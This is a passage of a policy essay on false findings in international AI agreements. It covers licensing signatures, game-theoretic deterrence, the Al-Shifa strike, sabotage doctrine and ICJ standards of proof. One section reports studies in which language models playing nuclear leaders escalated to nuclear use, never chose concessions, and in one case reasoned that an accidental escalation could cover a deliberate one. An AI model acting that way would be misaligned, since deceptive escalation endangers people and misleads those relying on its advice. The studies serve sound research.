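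Another safeguard is to prevent any one government from stopping chips by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Requiring several signatures on an order to stop chips makes a wrongful shutdown less likely, but in a licensing system it is easy to misapply this advice by requiring them on each renewal instead. The chips then stop if any one signature is missing, which makes a wrongful shutdown more likely.

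Suppose five organizations issue licenses, and each can sign on 99% of days, independently of the others. If a renewal needs all five signatures, it will fail about one day in 20. If any three are enough, it will fail about one day in 100,000. At least three organizations would then have to withhold their signatures to stop a cluster on purpose. These figures depend on the failures being independent. One expired certificate in software that all five use would prevent all of them from signing.

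No such compromise exists with only two parties, such as the United States and China in the draft agreement's council. If licenses needed both governments' signatures, either could shut down the other's data centers by refusing to sign, much as a single veto could bring back the sanctions on Iran. If licenses needed only one signature, each government could license its own forbidden training. They could add a third signatory and require two signatures of three, but the third party would then decide every case on which the governments disagreed, and both would have to trust it with their data centers.

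## What repeated false findings do to cooperation

A false finding may strain an agreement long after a wrongly shut down data center has resumed work, because one government now believes its partner cheated and the other knows it was falsely accused. Both must then decide whether to keep complying. Game theorists model such decisions as *repeated games*, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to what they think happened before.

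### Punishing states that complied

Suppose two states have agreed not to train large AI models. Every month, each state either complies or secretly trains, without seeing what the other does. If both comply, each gets 3 points, and if both train, each gets 1. If only one trains, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same numbers in his computer tournaments of the 1980s (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*).

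In any single month, a state gains more by training than by complying, whatever the other state does. It has a reason to comply only if training now could lead the other state to stop cooperating later. A finding must therefore have consequences, even though some findings will be false.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a false finding in any month when both states comply. If the first finding ends the agreement, the agreement has a 30% chance of lasting ten years (0.99¹²⁰). If each finding instead suspends the agreement for six months, during which both states train, the states comply for an average of 100 months before each suspension. The agreement is then suspended about 6% of the time, and each state averages 2.9 points a month.

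How short a suspension can be depends on how well the monitors detect cheating. Let f be the monthly chance of a finding when both states comply, d the chance when one of them trains, and k the length of the suspension in months. Training for a month gains a state 2 points and raises the chance of a suspension from f to d. The suspension costs it 2k/(1 + fk) points, slightly less than 2 per month because later false findings would have suspended some of those months anyway. Training does not pay if (d − f) × 2k/(1 + fk) is at least 2, which simplifies to

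k ≥ 1/(d − 2f)

With f at 1%, a three-month suspension is enough if the monitors catch a month's training half the time. If they catch it 20% of the time, the suspension has to last six months. If they catch it only 5% of the time, the suspension has to last 34 months, and false findings would keep the agreement suspended a quarter of the time.

These figures assume that states value next year's points as much as this month's, and that a month of secret training is worth only 2 extra points. A state that expected one secret run to give it a lasting lead would be much harder to deter. Even the threat of ending the agreement for good can deter cheating only up to a certain gain, and false findings lower that limit. At a 1% monthly rate of false findings, an agreement with this penalty lasts 100 months on average, so a state loses 200 points if it ends. With a 50% chance of detection, that loss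 deters cheating for gains of up to 98 points. At a 5% rate, the agreement lasts only 20 months on average, so a state has less to lose by cheating and the limit falls to 18 points.

### Green and Porter's cartel

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents the classic model of this problem, in which the members of a cartel have agreed to restrict output and keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce. A low price may mean that a firm cheated, or only that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

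If the trigger and the length of the price war are well chosen, no firm cheats. Every price war then follows a fall in demand, and every firm knows that its rivals did not cheat. They have to compete anyway, because excusing low prices would make cheating profitable. Under a treaty that worked the same way, governments would sometimes have to suspend the agreement while believing that nobody had broken it.

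The result depends on all the firms seeing the same price and knowing how often weak demand pushes it below the trigger. Two governments with separate intelligence services may disagree about whether a finding has occurred, and nobody has measured the false-finding rate of an AI agreement. A treaty is easier to enforce than a cartel in one respect, because a finding is usually against a particular state, while firms can't tell from a low price which of them, if any, cheated. The penalty under a treaty can therefore be a payment to the other party instead of a suspension that harms both.

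Economists who extended the model found that rare, severe punishments usually work better than frequent, mild ones, because extreme evidence separates cheating from bad luck more reliably. The same is true of the two states' agreement. Suppose a month's evidence leads to a finding whenever it scores above a threshold, and the scores follow the bell curves from the data-center example, averaging 0 for compliance and 2 for forbidden training.

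| Threshold | Monthly chance of a finding if both comply | Monthly chance if one trains | Shortest deterrent suspension | Time suspended | Time suspended with a 1% monthly fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 2 months | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 3 months | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 7 months | 0.9% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 45 months | 0.1% | 45% |

Without faults, the highest threshold is the best, although each suspension lasts almost four years. The last column adds a 1% monthly chance of a false finding that no threshold can prevent, such as one caused by a corrupted data feed. With this fault, the highest threshold is the worst. Deterrence would require suspensions of 81 months, and the fault would cause nearly all of them. The case for rare and severe punishment therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the rarest errors, and the record of missile warning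 suggests that engineers discover many of those only after they happen.

### Generosity and contrition

A simpler response to cheating is to retaliate in kind. The strategy Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments. Knight and colleagues reran the second one 25,000 times with the original programs, and Tit for Tat won 63% of the reruns.

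Players in those matches always saw each other's moves correctly. If two states are playing Tit for Tat and one wrongly believes that the other has trained, it trains the next month. The other trains the month after, and they keep alternating until another error breaks the pattern. Over a long enough game, they each average 2.25 points a month instead of 3, however rare the errors are. The runner-up in the reruns, a program by Otto Borufsen, played much like Tit for Tat but could break out of such alternating retaliation.

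*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three ways of coping with errors. *Generous* Tit for Tat leaves some apparent defections unpunished, and it did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. *Contrite* Tit for Tat does not retaliate when the other player punishes it for its own mistaken defection. Against players who had adapted to errors, it restored cooperation even faster than the generous version and without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov, which changes its move after a bad result, was not robust. For example, it cooperates every other round with an opponent who always defects.

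The two states can forgive only a limited share of findings and still deter secret training. A state gains 2 points from a month of secret training and loses 3 from a month of retaliation if it accepts the retaliation and complies. If monitors catch every violation, a state can forgive up to a third of findings. When it forgives a third, a false finding leads to two months of retaliation on average. With 80% detection, a state can forgive only one finding in six. If detection falls below about 67%, a single month of retaliation fails to deter even if it follows every finding.

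Contrition is harder to apply to treaties. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in which a player means to cooperate but defects by accident. A government whose laboratory broke the rules without permission is in that position and can admit the violation. After a false finding, the accused government has done nothing wrong, so it sees the penalty as an unprovoked attack. It would have to accept a limited penalty without retaliating because the agreed procedure had found it in violation. That would harm both sides less than endless retaliation, but it is a lot to ask of a government that knows it is innocent.

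People playing for money also become more tolerant when errors are possible. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated games in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's. When the computer reversed one move in eight and the rewards could sustain cooperation, players cooperated 63–77% of the time right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before punishing, and these strategies were among the most successful, though always defecting earned the most where rewards were too low to sustain cooperation. More frequent errors also reduced cooperation. In the games with the highest reward for cooperation, players cooperated 82% of the time when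 the computer reversed one move in 16, but only 59% when it reversed one in eight. The games lasted about eight rounds and the players earned $22 on average, so the results are at best suggestive for governments.

Waiting for a second finding would protect the two states well against false findings. If these are independent and occur in 1% of months, an agreement that ends only after findings in two consecutive months has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 30% if a single finding ends it. But a state that does prohibited training every month, with a 50% chance of detection each month, would then have six months on average before the agreement ended, instead of two. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a site with 4,000 chips needs three days to reach the prohibited level. Waiting also gives no protection if both findings have the same cause, such as a permitted job that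 runs for two months.

### Announcing the threshold

In an *inspection game*, an inspector chooses how to test and the inspected party chooses whether and how to cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes the game as a statistical test extended so that a cheating party can respond to the test's design.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic's *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (1975) describes an early scheme for nuclear plants in which the parties agree on a total false-alarm probability. The inspector divides it between the test of the material balance and the test of the operator's own figures so as to make detection as likely as possible. If the total is 5% and the inspector divides it equally between two independent tests, each gets about 2.5%. An operator planning a theft splits it between hiding it in measurement error and falsifying the data, choosing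 the split that is hardest to detect. The resulting probability is called the *guaranteed* detection probability because no other split of the same theft would be harder to catch. An alarm only opens a "second action level", at which the inspectors find out what happened.

A budget limits false alarms without assigning a loss to each one. Suppose instead that an AI enforcer penalizes a state after every alarm. A state gains 10 points if it cheats without setting off an alarm, loses 20 if penalized, and otherwise gets 0. The scores follow the same bell curves as before.

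| Announced threshold | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | Expected result of cheating | Expected result of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | −19.3 | −10.0 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | −15.2 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | −5.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | +5.2 | −0.03 |

At a threshold of 3, a state gains more by cheating than by complying. The highest threshold that deters cheating is about 2.4, where the false-alarm probability is 0.8%. Lowering the threshold further increases the advantage of complying over cheating until about 0.8, below which the advantage shrinks. At 0, a complying state is penalized half the time, so compliance offers it much less protection. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent states.

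The threshold has this effect only if the state knows it and expects the inspector to keep to it. Once the state is deterred, every alarm is false, so a sensible inspector will be tempted to ignore them all, and a state that foresees this will cheat. The solution, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*, is for the inspector to announce the rule first and be bound by it. This is probably game theory's best argument for an AI enforcer, since no official would have to decide to penalize a state that is almost certainly innocent. But the calculation works only with the right error rates, and it assumes a violation of fixed size. A state that can choose the size of its violation can keep it just below the announced threshold.

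Governments can also bind themselves without automation. A War on the Rocks article on AI chip verification proposes a jointly governed secretariat that would compare reports of chip use with other monitoring and ask for access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

An inspector seldom knows how much a rival would gain from cheating. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) addresses this uncertainty and describes an earlier, ad hoc approach of maximizing "excess deterrence". If that means the gap between complying and cheating, an inspector in the example would choose a threshold of 0.8 and accept a 21% false-alarm probability. A threshold of 2 cuts that probability to about a tenth and still keeps a fair margin. Better sensors make the choice easier and may also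 reduce the need for inspections. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) found that better verification technology would be used less often in agreements without an outside enforcer.

### False findings during a pause in AI development

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has the most detailed model of this kind for AI. A leading country and a follower agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either could secretly keep improving its systems. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5, before monitoring costs, if both comply, and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and there is no timely response, it gets 3.2 and the country that waited gets 0.6.

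The countries choose how much to spend on monitoring, which determines how many findings a month to expect if somebody is cheating. A finding is useful only within the *response window*, the time before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. The compliant country can then restart its own program, which turns the outcome into a race. If m is the monthly rate of findings and w the window in months, a cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

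m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383/w

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires 0.0319 findings a month, or about one every 31 months on average. At that rate, a secret advance has only a 32% chance of being detected in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a government would lose 1.5 points if caught and gain only 0.7 if not. The security is weak, however, because a government that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and did not estimate them from evidence.

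Each country must also gain at least as much from cooperating as it loses from monitoring. It gains 1.5 points from cooperating and loses 27 for every unit of m, so neither country will accept more than 0.0556 findings a month. The computing power available to a cheat keeps growing, which shortens the window and raises the rate needed for deterrence. In the baseline example, that rate exceeds the limit both countries will accept after month 18.9.

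Gan assumes that all of these findings are true, so two compliant countries never face one in the model. Gan shows that restarting is the best response to a "truthful" finding, and lists false findings among the omissions that could make agreement harder.

As a rough extension of the model, suppose false findings arise in 1% of months, nobody can tell them from true ones, and any finding starts the race. A compliant pause then has a 30% chance of ending early, and the gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to about 1.04. Because each country has less to lose, the rate of true findings needed to deter it rises from 0.0319 to about 0.052 a month. But the countries are now willing to pay for only 0.039. The pause fails on the first day, before any false finding, because neither country gains enough from it to pay for deterring the other. With the other numbers unchanged, the pause can work only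 if the false-finding rate is below about 0.6% a month.

Once findings can be false, restarting may not be the best response. A country that restarts after a false finding gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, while one that waits after a true finding gets 0.6 instead of 1.0. On these payoffs, waiting is better unless the finding is at least 79% likely to be true. If both countries are expected to comply, a finding will be less likely than that to be true, so the threat to restart stops being credible, as the inspector's threat did.

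The model also has no equivalent of a six-month suspension, because a race continues to its end once it starts. The countries could instead check a finding before they act on it. Gan calculates that a one-month delay in responding moves the last date at which the pause can be sustained from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If a month's investigation could weed out the false findings, the countries could start a pause that would otherwise be impossible, though it would be about four months shorter.

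## How a false finding could lead to sabotage or war

In Gan's model, a country that believes its rival has cheated restarts its own AI program. It could instead try to stop the rival's program by hacking or bombing the data center. If the finding was false, it would be attacking a country that had kept the agreement.

### Four steps to a war

The argument that a false finding could start a war has four premises:

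1. A government believes a false finding against a rival.
2. It thinks that waiting is more dangerous than acting.
3. It has a forceful response available, such as a cyberattack or a missile strike.
4. The rival, which knows it is innocent, sees the response as unprovoked aggression and strikes back.

If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, one in 16 false findings would lead to war. A political crisis makes all four steps more likely. If each had a 90% chance, about two in three false findings would lead to war.

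An independent check can keep officials from believing a false finding. The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 did not escalate because officers compared the warnings on their screens with the sensor data. Some false beliefs last much longer, as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction did before the 2003 invasion.

The second link depends on what a government expects to lose by waiting. Let p be the probability that the finding is true, H the harm from a real violation and W the harm from a mistaken attack. Suppose an investigation would settle the matter, but there is a probability q that a real violation would become unstoppable in the meantime. Attacking at once then has the lower expected harm if

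p > W / (W + qH)

If H is 100 times W and waiting would certainly be too late, a 1% chance that the finding is true is enough to justify an attack. An alarm from the workload classifier in the earlier example has a 3% chance of being true, so it would meet this threshold. If H is still 100 times W but there is only a 1% chance that waiting would be too late, the finding has to be at least 50% likely to be true. The threshold is also 50% if waiting would certainly be too late but a mistaken attack could start a war as harmful as the violation. A government that fears superintelligent AI and forgets the risk of war will therefore attack on very little evidence.

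Reliable ways to stop a violation without force would weaken the third link. The fourth link depends on how the accused state sees the response and whether it can strike back. A suspended chip license with a stated reason is easier for that state to tolerate than a missile strike.

### The strike on Al-Shifa

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired about 13 cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and others at training camps in Afghanistan. The strike on the factory killed a night watchman. The US government acted on a technical finding that is still in dispute, though no treaty monitor was involved.

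The main evidence was soil that a CIA operative had collected near the factory. The CIA reported that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and that only VX production could explain the amount. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were on the National Security Council staff at the time, described the other intelligence in The New York Review of Books (2001). Osama bin Laden was seeking chemical weapons and had put money into Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, which officials believed owned the factory. Officials also linked Iraqi weapons scientists to the site.

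Some of this support was less independent than it looked. Two days before the embassy bombings, White House counterterrorism staff wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan." Senior State Department officials thought they had reached a similar view independently, but the 9/11 Commission found that both groups had probably relied on the same report. Mary McCarthy, the White House official responsible for intelligence programs, initially warned that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options.

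Chemists questioned the soil test. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the CIA supposedly had the sample analyzed a month after collecting it. When a laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, it could recover less than 2% after five days. At that rate, practically none would be left after a month unless storage had slowed the breakdown. Tests commissioned by the factory's owner, Salah Idris, found neither EMPTA nor its main breakdown product, which probably lasts for years, in samples from the ruins.

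Benjamin replied in The New York Review of Books (2002) that Idris was suing the United States, that firefighters' water and seasonal rain had washed the site, and that the results had never been published. These are fair objections. The negative tests are also stronger evidence against production inside the factory than against EMPTA in the soil outside it.

Officials had made other mistakes. Several had not known that the factory made medicines, although it reportedly supplied more than half of Sudan's. According to Zill's *The Controversial U.S. Retaliatory Missile Strikes*, the government had relied on an internet search to conclude that it made none. Idris had also bought the factory only several months before the strike, and private investigators found no solid financial link between him and bin Laden. The CIA had reason to be careful with sources on Sudan. In 1996 it had withdrawn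 more than 100 reports of threats to Americans there after concluding they were fabricated, according to a *New York Times* article that Whitfield (1998) cited in Congress.

Sudan asked for a UN investigation, but the United States opposed it, which Human Rights Watch (1998) criticized. The United States also refused to let an independent laboratory test the soil. A federal district court dismissed the factory owners' lawsuit because it raised a "political question", and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on the same ground (Griffith, 2010). Clinton and his senior advisers told the 9/11 Commission that they had been right, but the commission knew of no independent evidence that supported the CIA's assessment. A former al-Qaeda member testified in 2001 that the group had helped with chemical weapons work in Khartoum, but at a site a few miles from the factory. Benjamin and Simon concede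 that the missiles may have hit the wrong place, though they think it more plausible that both sites were involved.

The first three steps of the argument clearly occurred: the government believed the finding, had the missiles ready, and feared waiting. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told the commission he had imagined sparing the factory and then seeing nerve gas used in the New York subway two weeks later. In an article that The Washington Times (2005) later reprinted, he wrote that not acting would have been "the height of irresponsibility".

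The fourth step occurred only in part. Sudan's president led an anti-American march, but Sudan did not strike back and had little means to. Al-Shifa is therefore good evidence that a government will use force on thin technical evidence, but it is little guide to how a nuclear-armed victim would respond. The strike may also have discouraged later uses of force, because the commission thought that the weakness of the Al-Shifa evidence probably contributed to later decisions about using force against bin Laden.

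### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want states to threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that built superintelligence could threaten its rivals' security if it kept control of the system, and everyone's if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the threat of sabotage alone might deter it.

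*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists forms of sabotage ranging from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centers or chip supply chains. It adds that stability would require each side to see enough of what the other is doing.

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened, while sabotage under MAIM is based on a guess about what a project will become. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress toward superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favors strict limits on AI, objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage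 could reliably stop a project. If both objections are right, states could attack harmless projects and fail to stop dangerous ones.

The possibility of secret sabotage creates a second kind of false alarm. Large training runs often stop because of ordinary hardware faults, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for one of these faults. The rival would then face retaliation for an attack that never took place.

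Defenses against hacking could raise the risk of a military strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. A state that had planned to quietly disrupt a suspicious training run would then have to choose between bombing it and doing nothing.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of MAIM by arguing that threats of sabotage are likely anyway, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They add that the right stabilizing measures can make these threats less dangerous. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks governments can just decline to adopt MAIM. It also makes accurate monitoring more important, because states already inclined to attack need only a plausible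 finding to do so.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models would handle such decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

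GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its highest score per game had a median of 175 without a deadline, which is roughly nuclear posturing, and 900 with one. This fits the second premise, that fear of waiting leads to force, although the deadline games also had different storylines.

Payne also included accidents, the game's closest equivalent to a false finding. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Some models also exploited their own accidents. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one, so an opponent would have had good reason to doubt an apology.

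*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead of games. Eight models each answered 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of answers, but it also had the highest rate of choosing no escalation, at 58%. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, so a government that tested a model once could not be confident of getting the same advice in a crisis.

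Results also depend on the test. Seven of the eight models in this benchmark chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study that found models most aggressive when they played the United States.

These experiments are weak evidence about what states would do. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. The models had no population to protect and no generals or allies to object. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The results are more relevant to the advice officials might receive. A model that never suggests a concession could narrow the options they consider, even if a person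 makes the final decision.

### Two defensive systems

Automated systems could also escalate a dispute without any model choosing to attack. Suppose the archive's data center needs licenses from a rival government's AI enforcer, and software protects each country's networks.

| Time | Automatic action | How the other side's software interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The enforcer mistakes the archive's job for training and stops 4,000 chips. | A cyberattack has disabled a data center. |
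| 02:01 | The host country's software disconnects all its data centers from foreign networks, including the monitoring feeds. | The host is hiding secret training. |
| 02:03 | The enforcer suspends every license in the country and probes its networks to restore monitoring. | The cyberattack is spreading. |
| 02:05 | The host's software disables the servers that the probes came from. | The host has attacked the rival's computers. |

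When officials join a call at 02:20, each government has records that seem to show the other attacked first. Only the first alarm was false, and every action was meant to be defensive.

Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each system responds. If every reply is 20% more severe than the action before it, the twelfth will be about nine times as severe as the original action. If every reply is 20% milder, the twelfth will be only 7% as severe. Neither government can ensure on its own that the exchange dies out, because it controls only half of the replies and may not know the other side's rules.

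### Hotlines, delay and bans on automatic force

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages traveled. In the 02:00 example, a call between technical staff could reveal within minutes that the data center had been summarizing documents. A hotline works best when the accused state can offer something the other side can check, such as job records or immediate access. A denial alone is less useful because a guilty government would say the same thing. A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

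A mandatory delay forbids force for a fixed time after a finding, which gives investigators time to work. Under the formula, however, a delay is hard to justify if a violation could soon become unstoppable. A large cluster could reach the draft agreement's limit within hours, and its operator could then copy the finished model elsewhere, so bombing the data center would not destroy it. In Gan's model, a slower response also shortens how long a pause can last. Still, crossing a computing limit is not itself a catastrophe, so waiting a few days will often do much less harm than a mistaken attack. States could further reduce the harm from waiting by temporarily pausing the suspected chips and preserving their records during the delay.

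A ban on automatic force would require a named official to approve any attack on another state, including a cyberattack. The ban should cover actions like the one at 02:05, which the host's software would have classified as defense. Another rule could allow each system one automatic protective step before it had to wait for a person. That rule would have ended the exchange at 02:01. Such rules are hard to verify, because a government can switch software from advising to acting in seconds. But each government has a selfish reason to follow them, since it would suffer from a war that its software started.

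These bans would not prevent mistakes that officials make themselves. President Clinton and all his principal advisers agreed to the strike on Al-Shifa after taking nearly two weeks to decide.

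## How much proof each response should require

Bombing a data center in response to an alarm should require far more evidence than asking its operator for job records. A mistaken request would take the operator an afternoon to answer, whereas a mistaken strike could start a war. A single threshold for both responses would be either too high for requesting records or too low for bombing.

### The decision rule

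Let p be the probability that a state has violated the agreement, M the loss if a real violation goes unanswered, and W the loss from acting against a state that complied. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pM, and acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)W. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)W, which simplifies to

p > W / (W + M)

The earlier formula for an immediate attack is the same rule, with M reduced because an investigation might still stop the violation in time.

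Suppose a missed violation costs 20 units.

| Response | Loss if the state complied | Probability of a violation required |
|---|---|---|
| Sending extra inspectors | 1 | 5% |
| Stopping a data center for several days | 10 | 33% |
| Missile strike | 1,000 | 98% |

A single alarm from the workload classifier means a 3% chance of a violation, which would not justify any of these responses. Two fully independent alarms would raise the chance to 51%, enough to justify stopping the data center but not attacking it.

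These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured the losses, and governments would disagree about them. A government that set M, the loss from a missed violation, at 2,000 units instead of 20 would need only a 33% probability of a violation to launch missiles. The rule cannot settle its disagreement with a government that used 20, but it does show that they disagree about M, which more sensor data would not resolve.

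The rule also assumes that the response prevents the whole loss. If a strike would come too late to prevent half of the loss, M falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 99%.

### Probability, standard and burden

A *standard of proof* is the strength of evidence that a decision requires, and a *burden of proof* determines which side must supply it. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* treats these as two separate questions that any court must answer. Both differ from the probability that the accusation is true.

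Suppose the evidence about the archive's data center makes a violation 40% likely. If the accuser has to show that a violation is more likely than not, the accusation fails. If the host state instead has to show with 98% certainty that it complied, the state loses on the same evidence, because its compliance is only 60% likely. Requiring 98% certainty of compliance means penalizing a state whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 2%.

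The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides legal disputes between states, normally requires the state making a claim to prove it. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* quotes the court as saying that "the applicant must establish its case". The court does not express its standards of proof as percentages. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in its judgments. The most lenient is *prima facie* proof, where the court accepts a party's evidence unless the other side rebuts it. This would suit an AI agreement's early stages, because the accused state would have to answer a plausible concern but not prove that nothing happened.

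### Mines, missiles and genocide

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines, of colluding with Yugoslavia to lay them, or at least of knowing about them. The International Court of Justice (1949) considered each accusation separately. Britain offered almost no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself. To support the collusion charge, Britain had a witness who said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. The court held that such a serious charge needed a "degree of certainty" that this evidence did not reach.

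Britain did prove that Albania knew about the mines. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and its lookout posts had a good view of it. The court's experts estimated that the minelayers would have spent at least two hours within about 500 meters of the coast. When the British found the minefield, Albania protested against the British ships but not against the mines. The court accepted such indirect evidence only if it left "no room for reasonable doubt", and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

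The court also held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that the state knew what happened there and does not shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to give an explanation and cannot just reply that it knows nothing. Because the victim often cannot collect evidence inside another country, the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". If a foreign customer trained a forbidden model in the archive's data center, the host government would therefore have to say what it had found out, but the location alone would not make it guilty.

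In the *Oil Platforms* case, the state that used force had to justify it. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and argued that it was defending itself after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had not met its burden of proving that Iran fired the missile. The evidence on the mine was stronger, because searchers had found moored mines with Iranian serial numbers in the same area, but the court still considered it inconclusive. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, in a separate opinion, criticized the court for not saying exactly what standard of proof the United States had failed to meet. A government considering a strike like the one on Al-Shifa could not learn from the judgment how much evidence it would need.

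The court was more explicit in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It required "fully conclusive" evidence, and it would infer an intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference was reasonable. According to Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, the evidence met this standard only for the massacre at Srebrenica. The court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish that genocide, but not for committing it. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) criticizes the court for applying the standard with little flexibility, even though evidence of intent is hard to obtain.

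That criticism may have had some effect. On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice found in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority. The judges split 9 to 6 over the proof of intent. Marko Milanovic argues in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the court kept its high standard but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before. A written standard therefore constrains a decision less than it seems to, because judges still have to decide when the evidence meets it.

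The court also relied on UN investigators who had used a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". It treated their findings with some caution but considered their methods rigorous, according to EJIL: Talk!. An AI agreement could similarly have technical staff report whatever they have reasonable grounds to believe, but require stronger proof before a council makes a finding.

The ICJ and the decision rule both adjust the standard of proof to the stakes, but they can do so in opposite directions. The court demands more certainty for a graver charge, while under the rule a more harmful violation has a larger M, which lowers the threshold. A lower threshold makes sense if the response can still prevent the harm, but the court was judging events that had already happened. An AI enforcer would both prevent harm and judge past conduct, so it could reasonably pause a suspected training run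 on moderate evidence and still require much stronger evidence before anyone declared the state guilty.

### Testing the innocent explanation

For the Myanmar case, Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts need a method for examining alternative explanations. They should ask whether the evidence supports the alternative and whether it would rule out the charge if true.

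Both questions matter in the case of the archive's data center. The contract and job records support the explanation that the chips were summarizing documents. At full load, though, the chips could have completed about twice the draft agreement's limit in those six days. If the records accounted for only 40% of the computing, the unexplained 60% would still be enough for a forbidden training run, so the explanation would not clear the operator even though it was true. If the records accounted for 90%, the remainder would be only a fifth of the limit, too little to support the suspicion of a run above it.

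### When inspectors cannot verify

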